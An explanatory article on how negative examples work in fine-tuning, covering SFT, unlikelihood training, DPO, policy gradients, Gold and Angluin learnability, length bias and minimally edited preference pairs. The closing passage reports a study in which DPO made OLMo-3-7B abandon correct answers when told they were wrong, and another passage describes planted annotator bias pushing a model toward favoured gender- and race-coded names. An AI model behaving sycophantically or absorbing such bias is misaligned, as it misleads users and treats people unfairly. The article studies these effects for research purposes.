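# What negative examples add to preference and contrastive training

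## Positive and negative examples, and the objectives that use them

In fine-tuning, developers train a language model that already writes fluent text on further examples so that it behaves in a particular way. The simplest form uses only positive examples, which are responses the model should give, and training raises their probability. Many methods also use negative examples, which are responses whose probability training lowers, either outright or relative to a better response to the same prompt. Chat assistants learn part of their manner from comparisons in which people or other models marked one of two replies as worse. Models that solve mathematics problems learn partly from their own failed attempts.

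The contribution of negative examples is hard to establish. A model's probabilities must sum to one, so training on good answers alone already takes some probability away from bad ones. Researchers who add negative examples also tend to change the loss function or the source of the data, and their findings disagree.

### How a response gets its probability

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

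$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with trainable parameters $\theta$. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. Long responses have very small probabilities, so researchers use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

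Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts with good responses and minimises the average negative log-probability of those responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\; \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Each update moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of this loss, which makes the given response slightly more probable.

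For example, a model asked "What is the capital of Australia?" might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.30, "Sydney" 0.60 and "Melbourne" 0.10, if each answer is a single token and all other tokens are ignored. An SFT step on "Canberra" raises its logit by the learning rate times 0.70, which is one minus its probability. The step lowers every other logit by the learning rate times that token's own probability, which is 0.60 for Sydney and 0.10 for Melbourne. Sydney's logit therefore falls even though nobody has labelled it wrong, and it falls more than Melbourne's only because the model gave Sydney a higher probability.

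### Three meanings of "negative example"

The literature uses "negative example" for things that enter training in quite different ways. In preference training, it means the rejected response in a preference pair, which is two responses to the same prompt with one marked chosen and the other rejected. The label is comparative, so a rejected response may be good but less good than the chosen one.

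In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to a prompt, and a program or a second model scores them. An answer that scores low becomes a negative example. Nobody chooses it in advance or pairs it with a particular right answer.

A contrast case is an example of ordinary behaviour in a setting where the behaviour being trained should be absent. The model learns to imitate it, and training does not directly lower the probability of any response. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to mention goblins under the system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message) "You are a helpful assistant". Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then also mentioned goblins in 39.4% of replies under other system prompts. This rate was only 4.0% when the training data included ordinary replies that the original model had written with no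 system prompt. The extra replies do not seem to have simply diluted the goblin training, because the rate under the training prompt was higher with them (62.7%) than without them (56.0%).

Teaching with negative examples predates language models by decades. In a 1970 doctoral thesis at MIT, Patrick Winston described a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from structures of toy blocks. He gave it both arches and near-misses, which fail to be arches in one respect, such as having two uprights that touch. Noise-contrastive estimation, which Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen published in 2010, fits a statistical model by training it to distinguish real data from artificial noise. Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, trace the use of negative examples in language processing to word2vec, which learns to represent words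 as vectors by training partly on deliberately misplaced words. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, brought the practice to text generation. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues had shown that people could train game-playing and simulated robotic agents by repeatedly saying which of two short clips looked better. Others applied this approach to language models, and most preference training today descends from it.

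### Pushing down a response by itself

The most direct negative loss is SFT with the sign reversed, which minimises $\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$, where $y^-$ is the bad response. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that this loss can make the model collapse. The logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so training can keep reducing the loss by suppressing the response, even when its probability is almost zero. In the Australian example, if Sydney's probability is already down to 0.01, the gradient of the reversed loss with respect to Sydney's logit is still 0.99, so training keeps pushing the logit down.

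Unlikelihood training avoids this by raising the probability of *not* producing the token. At each step $t$ it adds a penalty over a set $\mathcal{C}_t$ of unwanted tokens to the usual likelihood term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}^{t}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_t} \log\bigl(1 - \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The downward push on an unwanted token's logit is now proportional to the token's probability, so the push is close to zero when that probability is 0.01.

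Welleck and colleagues designed the loss to reduce repetition. When their baseline model always took the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text, so they used words that had already appeared as the unwanted tokens. In principle, the loss works equally well when the unwanted token is a wrong answer. With $\alpha = 1$, one step on the pair "Canberra" and "Sydney" raises Canberra's logit by 1.15, lowers Sydney's by 1.20 and raises Melbourne's by 0.05. Welleck and colleagues derive the general form of this last effect. When the unwanted token has more than half the probability, the penalty frees so much of it that tokens that are neither correct nor unwanted also gain.

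Penalizing a whole sentence is less precise than penalizing a single token, because a right and a wrong answer usually share most of their words and the penalty falls on the shared words too. Tuan and Wang cite the large downward gradients from this penalty as one reason unlikelihood training so easily breaks a model's language.

### Preference pairs, the reference model and DPO

Learning from human preferences originally took two stages. Developers first trained a reward model, a network that assigns a response a numerical score $r(x,y)$, on people's choices between responses. They then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score highly. Since a reward model is reliable only on text of roughly the sort it was trained on, they added a KL penalty, a cost on how far the model's output distribution moves from that of a reference model, a frozen copy from before this training:

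$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and $\beta$ sets the price of departing.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. The best possible solution to the problem above has a known form: it is the reference model's distribution, with each response reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Read backwards, this means that any model is the best solution for some reward, namely

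$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The usual statistical model of choice, due to Bradley and Terry, makes the probability that a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ equal to $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\sigma(0)$ is one half. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, so the prompt's term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

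$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)} \log \sigma\bigl(\hat r_\theta(x,y^+) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^-)\bigr)$$

No separate KL penalty appears, because $\hat r_\theta$ already contains $\beta$ and the reference model.

The direction of a DPO update splits into two parts:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\, \mathbb{E}\; w \,\bigl( \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}_{\text{upward}} \;-\; \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}_{\text{downward}} \bigr), \qquad w = \sigma\bigl(\hat r_\theta(x,y^-) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^+)\bigr)$$

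The upward part is exactly an SFT step on the chosen response, and the downward part is a sign-reversed SFT step on the rejected response. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of downward term a negative gradient, a name still in use.

Both parts carry the same weight $w$. It is one half at the start of training, when the model and the reference model are identical. It approaches one if the model shifts towards the rejected response, and zero as the model shifts towards the chosen one. This keeps training from pushing the rejected response down indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues also tried the same two parts without the weight, and on a summarisation task the resulting model degenerated into repeating the word "when". They call that version "unlikelihood", though it is the plain reversed loss.

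The weight depends on how much the model's preference for the chosen response has grown relative to the reference model, not on which response it currently ranks higher. In the Australian example, the model starts by assigning Sydney twice the probability of Canberra, yet the pair gets a weight of one half, the same as a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. The weight also falls slowly as the preference grows. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, it reaches 0.05 only once the chosen response's log-probability has gained about 29 units on the rejected one's. A long reply can achieve this through small changes to many tokens, but the model would have to become extremely certain of a one-word answer.

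Because the two responses share a weight, how much training raises the chosen response's probability also depends on the rejected response. Tuan and Wang point out that once the rejected response is nearly impossible, the weight is close to zero and training stops raising the chosen one. The loss depends only on the gap between the two, so the chosen response may even lose probability while the gap grows, which researchers call likelihood displacement.

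### Sampled answers and the signed advantage

Reinforcement learning draws its examples from the model during training. The policy gradient ("policy" being the field's word for the model) minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PG}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\; A(x,y)\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where the gradient passes through the log-probability only, and training treats the sampled answers as fixed. The advantage $A(x,y)$ is the reward of an answer compared with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. In GRPO, a common algorithm of this family, it is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the term an SFT step of a certain size, and a negative one makes it a step in reverse. An answer of middling quality can therefore be a positive example in one group and a negative example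 in another.

On-policy data are answers from the current model. Off-policy data come from a person, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model writes both responses of each pair, so the pairs are on-policy at the first update and become more off-policy as the model changes. Many DPO runs instead use public datasets written by other models. The distinction matters for negatives because an on-policy wrong answer is a mistake the model currently makes. A fixed dataset might keep training the model to reject "Vienna" as the capital of Australia, an answer the model would never have given.

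Suppose the model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times, and the answers match the probabilities it assigns: three Canberra, six Sydney and one Melbourne. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.3. GRPO then gives each "Canberra" an advantage of about +1.53 and each wrong answer about −0.65.

Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write all such methods as one update, the average of a coefficient times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. The coefficient is always 1 in SFT, takes either sign in reinforcement learning, and is $+\beta w$ or $-\beta w$ in DPO. The rows below show how one step pushes the three logits for the Australian question. Each objective has its own scale, so only the signs and proportions within a row are meaningful.

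| Objective | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on "Canberra" | +0.70 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 1 | +1.15 | −1.20 | +0.05 |
| DPO, first step, β = 0.1 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Policy gradient, reward minus average | +0.21 | −0.18 | −0.03 |
| Policy gradient, right answers only | +0.21 | −0.18 | −0.03 |

The last two rows are the same because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. With rewards of 1 and 0, the wrong answers' negative coefficients therefore do not change the average direction of a single on-policy step. They do change individual steps, since a sample that happened to contain too many Sydneys would push Sydney down harder and Melbourne less. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. Anything new the model learns from the minus sign alone must come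 from these effects or from what accumulates over many steps.

### The positive-only control

The probability of Sydney, the wrong answer, falls in every row of the table, including the two with no negative example. So neither a fall in that probability nor a better score after training is evidence that negative examples caused the change. To find out whether they did, we can compare the run with a positive-only control, which leaves out the negative examples but uses the same prompts, the same good responses from the same source, and the same amount of training.

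Few comparisons meet that standard. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model by SFT on the chosen responses alone. In summarisation it barely improved on its starting point, while DPO, from the same starting point, produced summaries that GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred to the human-written ones about 61% of the time. This gap can't be attributed to the rejected summaries alone, because the SFT run also lacked the reference model and the shared weight. Wang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect. Early in training, they removed only the part of the DPO update that lowers the probability of the rejected response, and the win rate dropped. But the rejected response still affected the weight on the chosen one, and removing half of the update also changed its size.

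Comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning are harder to interpret, because the two differ both in where the responses come from and in whether any of them get a negative coefficient. Reinforcement learning tends to damage a model's older skills less than SFT does, and Lai and colleagues (2025) attributed this to the negative examples. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) separated the two factors by training a model on science questions in four ways. GRPO used on-policy data with negatives, and a variant of it used on-policy data but learned only from correct samples. SFT used fixed data without negatives, while SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, used fixed data with wrong answers from an outside model as negatives. The correct-samples-only variant preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, and SimPO did about as badly as SFT, so the difference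 came from the on-policy data rather than the negatives.

That is good evidence about forgetting, but only on one task with one model of 3 billion parameters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarises the experiment as showing that negative gradients have no discernible effect on generalisation, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports. Another result suggests that they may improve success on the trained task itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports that GRPO outperformed a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers. But that method reinforced every correct answer equally, whereas GRPO also scaled each answer's coefficient by its score from a reward model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from penalising mistakes.

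## What negative examples make learnable in theory

Experiments rarely remove the negative examples while keeping everything else the same. In learning theory this is easy, because the theorist decides exactly what information a learner receives and can prove what any learner could do with it. For some collections of languages, no learner can distinguish the languages using positive examples alone, however many it sees, but a very simple learner can do so once the examples include labelled errors.

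### Gold's model

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a model of language learning in which a language is a set of strings. The strings could be English sentences, correct answers or whole numbers. The learner knows a list of candidate languages, possibly infinite, that includes the target. Strings from the target arrive one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and each appears eventually. After each string the learner names a candidate. It identifies the target "in the limit" if, from some point on, it always names the target. It does not have to know that it has reached that point.

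An adversary picks the target and the order of the strings, so a successful learner has to handle every possible target and order. Gold compared two kinds of stream: a *text*, which contains only strings in the target, and an *informant*, which contains every possible string, each labeled by whether it belongs to the target. A negative example in this setting is a string labeled "no", and there are no probabilities for training to lower.

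### Why positive examples are not enough

Take the strings a, aa, aaa and so on. The candidates are all the finite sets of these strings, plus the one infinite set that contains every string. Suppose that a learner can identify each of the finite languages from a text. An adversary can then make it fail on the infinite one:

1. The adversary shows "a" again and again until the learner names {a}. The learner must do so at some point, because an endless run of "a" is a proper text for {a}.
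2. The adversary shows "aa" again and again until the learner names {a, aa}, which must happen for the same reason.
3. The adversary goes on to "aaa", then "aaaa", and never stops.

The whole stream contains every string, so it is a text for the infinite language. But the learner has named a finite language infinitely many times, so it never settles on the right answer. The argument holds however the learner works, so more memory or computing power would not help. It also applies to every larger collection that includes these candidates, such as the regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise.

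The same task is easy with an informant. The learner names the infinite language until it receives a string labeled "no". That label shows that the target is finite, which no number of positive examples could show. From then on, the learner names the set of positive examples it has seen, which eventually contains every string in the target.

Gold proved that an informant is enough to learn any countable collection of languages, meaning one whose members can be listed. The learner names the first candidate on the list that is consistent with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the target differs from it on some string, and the label of that string eventually rules the candidate out. With a text, the learner can get stuck on a candidate that contains the whole target and more, because every positive example is consistent with it. Such overgeneralisation is the only error that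 positive examples cannot correct in this way.

### Angluin's condition

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when positive examples suffice. Each candidate $L$ in the collection $\mathcal{C}$ needs a *tell-tale*, a finite set $T_L$ of its strings that no smaller candidate inside $L$ also contains:

$$\text{for every } L \in \mathcal{C} \text{ there is a finite } T_L \subseteq L \text{ such that no } L' \in \mathcal{C} \text{ has } T_L \subseteq L' \subsetneq L$$

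The learner now names the first candidate that contains all the examples so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. Suppose a candidate $L$ is too large, meaning the target $K$ lies strictly inside it. If the tell-tale of $L$ had appeared, we would have $T_L \subseteq K \subsetneq L$, which the condition rules out. So the learner never names a language that is too large.

The collection of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on meets the condition. For example, the number 6 is the tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because every candidate that contains 6 also contains all its multiples. Any finite collection of candidates also meets the condition. The infinite language in the worked case above has no tell-tale, because every finite set of its strings is itself a candidate.

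*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) uses another collection that fails, one that looks more like a rule someone might want a model to follow. The possible responses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are acceptable or all but one are. However many acceptable responses the learner has seen, infinitely many others could still be the exception, whereas a single negative example would identify it.

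### Producing valid strings and covering all of them

A language model only has to write acceptable text, not name the language it has learned. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) therefore required the learner, instead of identifying the language, to eventually output only strings that belong to the target and that it has not yet seen. Every candidate language has to be infinite, or the learner would run out of new strings, so the worked case with finite languages no longer applies. They proved that a single algorithm can do this for every countable collection of such languages from positive examples alone.

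For the collection with at most one exception, the learner can always output the number after the largest one it has seen. Once it has seen a number larger than the exception, every output is acceptable, even though the learner never identifies the exception.

The general algorithm keeps the candidates that contain all the examples so far. From these it picks each one that is a subset of every remaining candidate before it on the list, so its picks form a nested chain. Any candidate ahead of the target that lacks some target string drops out when that string appears. Once all of these are gone, the target is in the chain and every later member is a subset of it. The algorithm outputs strings from the last member of the chain that it has examined, so its output is then valid even though it can't tell which member is the target. However, this last member may be a small part of the target, and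 it may shrink as more examples arrive.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that this drawback is often unavoidable. If a collection fails Angluin's condition, no generator that writes one token at a time can eventually produce all the unseen valid strings and no invalid ones. This is true even when the examples are drawn at random rather than ordered by an adversary. In their follow-up on characterizations, Kalavasis and colleagues extended the result to every kind of generator. The result holds because a generator that covers exactly one language has in effect identified it.

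Allowing the generator to omit a finite number of valid strings helps somewhat. For the collection with one possible exception, it can output every number larger than those it has seen. But its range then never stops changing, and Kalavasis and colleagues showed that Angluin's full condition applies again if the range must eventually stay fixed. Even without that requirement, no generator can succeed on the regular languages.

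With negative examples, a learner can achieve full coverage for every countable collection, because it can identify the target as in Gold's result and then generate from all of it. Without them, a learner in this model can still produce valid output, but often not the full range of it.

Labels can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, let a learner ask $f$ questions of the form "is this string in the language?" and receive true answers. One class they studied consists of languages whose recognising machines never return to a state they have left. For a finite collection $\mathcal{C}$ of these, with an alphabet of $|\Sigma|$ symbols and machines of at most $s$ states, the number of examples that is certain to be enough falls as follows:

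$$|\Sigma|^{\,|\mathcal{C}|(s-1)+1} \;\longrightarrow\; |\Sigma|^{\,(|\mathcal{C}|-f)(s-1)+1}$$

With two symbols and five states, each question divides the number by 16. These are upper bounds, so the real saving may be smaller, and not all of it comes from negatives, because some answers will be "yes". For some collections too large to fit in a list, positive examples alone are not enough even to generate valid strings, but adding unlimited questions of this kind makes generation possible. That result comes from *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025), a paper on noise and feedback that shares its main title with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's.

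### Detecting hallucinations

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies the same framework to hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. The target language is the set of true statements, and the model is treated as the set of statements it can produce. A detector reads a stream of true statements, may check whether the model can produce any given statement, and must eventually decide correctly whether the model can produce anything false.

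From true statements alone, this is possible exactly when the collection meets Angluin's condition. If a learner can identify the target, it can compare the model's statements with it. Conversely, anyone with a working detector can identify the target by testing each candidate as if it were a model's output. A candidate that contains all the examples and that the detector continues to pass is neither too small nor too large. (To illustrate an impossible case, Karbasi and colleagues use the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and so on. That is a slip, since this collection meets the condition, but the theorem does not depend on it.)

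With labelled errors, detection is possible for every countable collection. The detector checks only the statements labelled false and flags the model if it can produce one of them. Any false statement the model can produce eventually appears in the stream, so the detector will find it.

Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. The support is fairly loose because the proof requires every false statement to be labeled eventually. They leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether it could work with noisy ones. The impossibility result also concerns one verdict on everything a model could ever produce. For a single statement, positive examples are enough in the limit, because the detector can call the statement false until it appears among the true ones. Such a detector is impractical, since it rejects every true statement missing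 from its data.

Human feedback also tends to consist of comparisons rather than the labels these proofs assume. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, studied pairs in which exactly one string is valid and the learner is not told which. On clean data, a learner can identify fewer collections from such pairs than from positive examples. For example, if the target is either the even or the odd numbers, the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on fit both, but a single positive example would show which is correct.

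Errors in the data can reverse the ranking. Suppose exactly one number is unacceptable, and a stream of positive examples may contain one mistake. An adversary can show every number once, so any of them could be the unacceptable one. In the paired version, each correct pair contains the unacceptable number, so the learner can find it by looking for the number that keeps appearing, even if a finite number of pairs are wrong.

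Li and colleagues point out that a comparison that shows its direction is a different kind of signal. A preference pair has a direction, but its responses may both be acceptable or both be wrong, so it does not supply the labels in Gold's informant either.

### From worst cases to trained models

The impossibility results hold even for a learner with unlimited memory and computing power, so making a real model larger does not get around them. The positive results apply less well to real models, because a proof that some learner could use negative examples does not show that gradient descent will. But the impossibility results only rule out a learner that succeeds on every candidate, with any order or source of examples, and a developer usually needs much less than that.

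Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a learner that has to decide whether the target language contains all strings or only those of even length. No fixed number of even-length examples makes the answer certain. But if the examples are drawn at random, and half the strings drawn from the larger language would have even length, then that language would produce twenty even-length strings in a row only about once in a million times, so the absence of odd-length strings is evidence against it. This is consistent with the finding that random examples don't make identification possible, because that finding allows any sampling distribution, including ones in which the informative strings are extremely rare.

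Prior expectations can also substitute for negative examples. In Gold's setting, we can think of them as the order in which a learner tries the candidates. A learner will not overgeneralise if it tries every narrower candidate before a broader one, and any finite list can be ordered this way. In the worked case this is impossible, because the infinite language would have to come after infinitely many finite ones. A learner can avoid this problem by excluding some improbable candidates. Linguists have used Gold's theorem to argue that children must be born with expectations about grammar, because they are seldom told which sentences are ungrammatical.

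Pretraining on a large amount of text already makes many of the wrong generalisations that an adversary could exploit improbable for a language model. Negative examples may therefore have less to rule out than the theory suggests, and a few hundred wrong answers seem to be enough to bring out knowledge already in the model. Training on positive examples also lowers the probability of everything else, as with "Sydney" in the Australian example. In Gold's model, by contrast, one valid string is no evidence against another.

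But expectations help only if they favour the rule the developer intends. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a learner that works through a list of candidate languages in order and reaches one that is too broad before it reaches the target. It stays there forever, because every positive example fits. Developers run this risk when they want a behaviour with an unusual boundary. The examples missing from a random sample might reveal that boundary, but people select fine-tuning data, so a gap may only mean that nobody thought to include those examples.

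The goblin experiment of Zhao and colleagues looks like a case of this. The training examples fitted both the rule "mention goblins under this system prompt" and the rule "mention goblins", and the trained model often mentioned them under other system prompts too. Adding ordinary replies largely stopped this, although no label marked goblins as wrong under those other prompts. The ordinary replies probably worked because, in a language model, raising the probability of one reply leaves less probability for others, including replies about goblins.

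## What a preference pair teaches: the difference between two responses

Unlike the ordinary replies in the goblin experiment, the two responses in a preference pair matter only in comparison with each other, so the model learns only from their differences. Those differences depend as much on the rejected response as on the chosen one.

### Why shared features cancel

Suppose a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features, where $f_k$ is the amount of feature $k$ and $v_k$ is its weight. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, the probability that a person prefers the chosen response is then

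$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_k v_k\,\bigl[f_k(y^+) - f_k(y^-)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

If both responses have the same amount of a feature, its term in the reward difference is zero for any weight, so the label contains no evidence about that weight. The argument also applies to rewards that aren't sums of features. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) point out in *BA-DPO* that DPO cannot detect any change in reward that is the same for both responses in a pair.

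For example, we can describe an answer by its politeness (1 if polite), its correctness (1 if correct) and its length in sentences. If the chosen answer is (1, 1, 3) and the rejected one is (1, 0, 2), the difference is (0, 1, 1). Politeness is the same in both answers, but correctness and length differ, and we cannot tell from the label which of them mattered. A judge who cares only about correctness would have picked this answer, and so would one who only prefers longer answers.

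SFT on the chosen answer has a different effect. Take a toy model whose log-probability for a response is a weighted sum of the three features, minus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ with respect to the weights is then $f(y) - \bar f$, where $\bar f$ is the average of the features over the model's own responses. If that average is (0.5, 0.4, 2), an SFT step pushes the weights in the direction (0.5, 0.6, 1), which makes the model more polite, more often correct and wordier. DPO subtracts the rejected answer's gradient from the chosen one's, so the average cancels and the push is (0, 1, 1) times the factor $\beta w$.

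SFT therefore compares the chosen response with what the model usually writes, while DPO compares it with one particular alternative. Changing that alternative changes the lesson, even if the chosen answer stays at (1, 1, 3):

| Rejected answer | Difference | What the pair favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 1) | correctness and length |
| (1, 0, 3) | (0, 1, 0) | correctness |
| (0, 0, 3) | (1, 1, 0) | politeness and correctness |
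| (1, 0, 6) | (0, 1, −3) | correctness and brevity |

When the rejected answer differs from the chosen one only in correctness, the comparison excludes irrelevant features. If the two are badly matched, it also includes other differences, such as the brevity in the last row.

In a real network the cancellation is only approximate, because two polite answers use different words and their gradients differ. Even exact cancellation only means that the pair doesn't push a feature in either direction, so politeness may still drift as other things change.

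Rejected responses also have to differ systematically from the model's random samples to change the average update. If they are plain random samples, the terms that lower their probability average to zero in the first DPO update, which leaves an SFT step scaled by $\beta/2$. Matching can still reduce the noise, because irrelevant features then cancel within each pair rather than only on average across many pairs. Rejected responses that another model wrote, or that a judge singled out as bad, can also change the average direction of the update.

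### Length bias and other mismatches

Length is the best-known feature that enters training this way. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of the theory, human annotators and reward models prefer longer responses even when quality is equal. Chosen responses therefore tend to be longer than rejected ones, and the DPO gradient favours length. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) published the first study of this problem in DPO, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They added a term to the loss that discourages the model from exploiting length, and length-controlled win rates improved by up to 20%.

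*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) describes a more direct test, which split one preference dataset by whether the chosen or the rejected response was longer. Training on the two parts gave different results, although the data came from the same distribution. The full dataset gave results similar to those from the part with longer chosen responses, as one would expect if most pairs are of that kind.

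Length can also inflate the measured benefit of DPO, because the judges that score the trained model may favor long answers too. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares the open Tülu 2 models before and after DPO. On the usual benchmark, DPO raised the win rate by 4.73 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 6.47 for the 13-billion and 8.33 for the 70-billion. When the competing answers were matched for length, the gains were 3.20, 5.10 and 6.96. So length accounted for between a sixth and a third of the measured gain.

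The same thing can happen with any feature that annotators favour. Ferrara and colleagues ended each response in a preference dataset with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race. They then simulated 60 annotators biased towards some of the names. The model initially used the favoured and unfavoured signatures equally often, but after DPO it gave the favoured kind a probability of 0.96.

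A modest bias in the labels can become a strong one in the model because of $\beta$. The average planted bias was about 1.0 in log-odds, so an annotator choosing between equally good answers would pick the favoured name about 73% of the time. In DPO's best solution, a reward difference of $c$ multiplies the model's odds by $e^{c/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, the factor is about 22,000, so even 0.96 is far short of where training would end if run to completion.

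The labels can't show whether a feature should be rewarded or whether all the annotators share a bias towards it, because the choices would be the same either way. Someone has to declare the feature irrelevant. Ferrara and colleagues do this by adding a bias term to the DPO loss for pairs in which only one response has the feature. A pair gets less weight if the bias already explains why a response won, and more if the response won despite the bias. Pairs that match on the feature get the ordinary update. This removed 81 to 95% of the shift caused by the planted biases, but only about half of the increase in response length that DPO caused on MultiPref, a dataset labeled by real annotators.

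### Minimally edited pairs

Another approach is to build pairs that differ as little as possible. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) sampled an answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they wanted to improve, and had the stronger GPT-4-turbo revise it. The original became the rejected response and the revision the chosen one. They compared this method, which they call CLAIR, with three other ways of making pairs for the same 32,000 prompts. The overlap in the table is the share of distinct tokens the two responses have in common, and the edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other.

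| Dataset | How the pair arises | Overlap | Edit distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLAIR | Llama's answer and GPT-4-turbo's revision of it | 43% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | Two answers from Llama, ranked by a judge | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | Two answers from other models, ranked by a judge | 18% | 1,203 |
| Stronger preferred | Llama's answer and a fresh one from GPT-4-turbo | 24% | 1,607 |

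The revised pairs gave the best results. The best model trained on them improved by 7.65% on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark whose rankings agree closely with human rankings, closing 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. That model used anchored preference optimization, an objective that resembles DPO but specifies whether each response's probability should rise or fall. Versions of this objective also beat SFT on the chosen responses alone on all four datasets.

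The most informative comparison is between the revisions and the fresh answers, because GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen response and Llama wrote the rejected one in both datasets, so the quality of the writer can't explain the difference. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the closer match within pairs was the main reason for the gain. They also report that training on high-quality outputs can make a model worse if the pairs differ in several uncontrolled ways. But a revision is also closer to what Llama would have written, which may make it easier to learn from. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need to keep the chosen responses fixed and change only the rejected ones.

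The edits were also less minimal than the name suggests. In one printed example, Llama's answer gives the number of Parisian restaurants in a table as two, and the revision corrects it to three. The revision also embellishes the answer with a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". The pair is still (0, 1, 1) on the three features.

### Differences that no single pair reveals

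Length is easy to see, but Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a difference that was almost invisible in individual pairs. They studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training data and intermediate versions. To measure sycophancy, they told the model that its correct answers to factual questions were wrong and counted how often it switched to an incorrect answer. The rate rose from 12% before the DPO stage to 32% after it.

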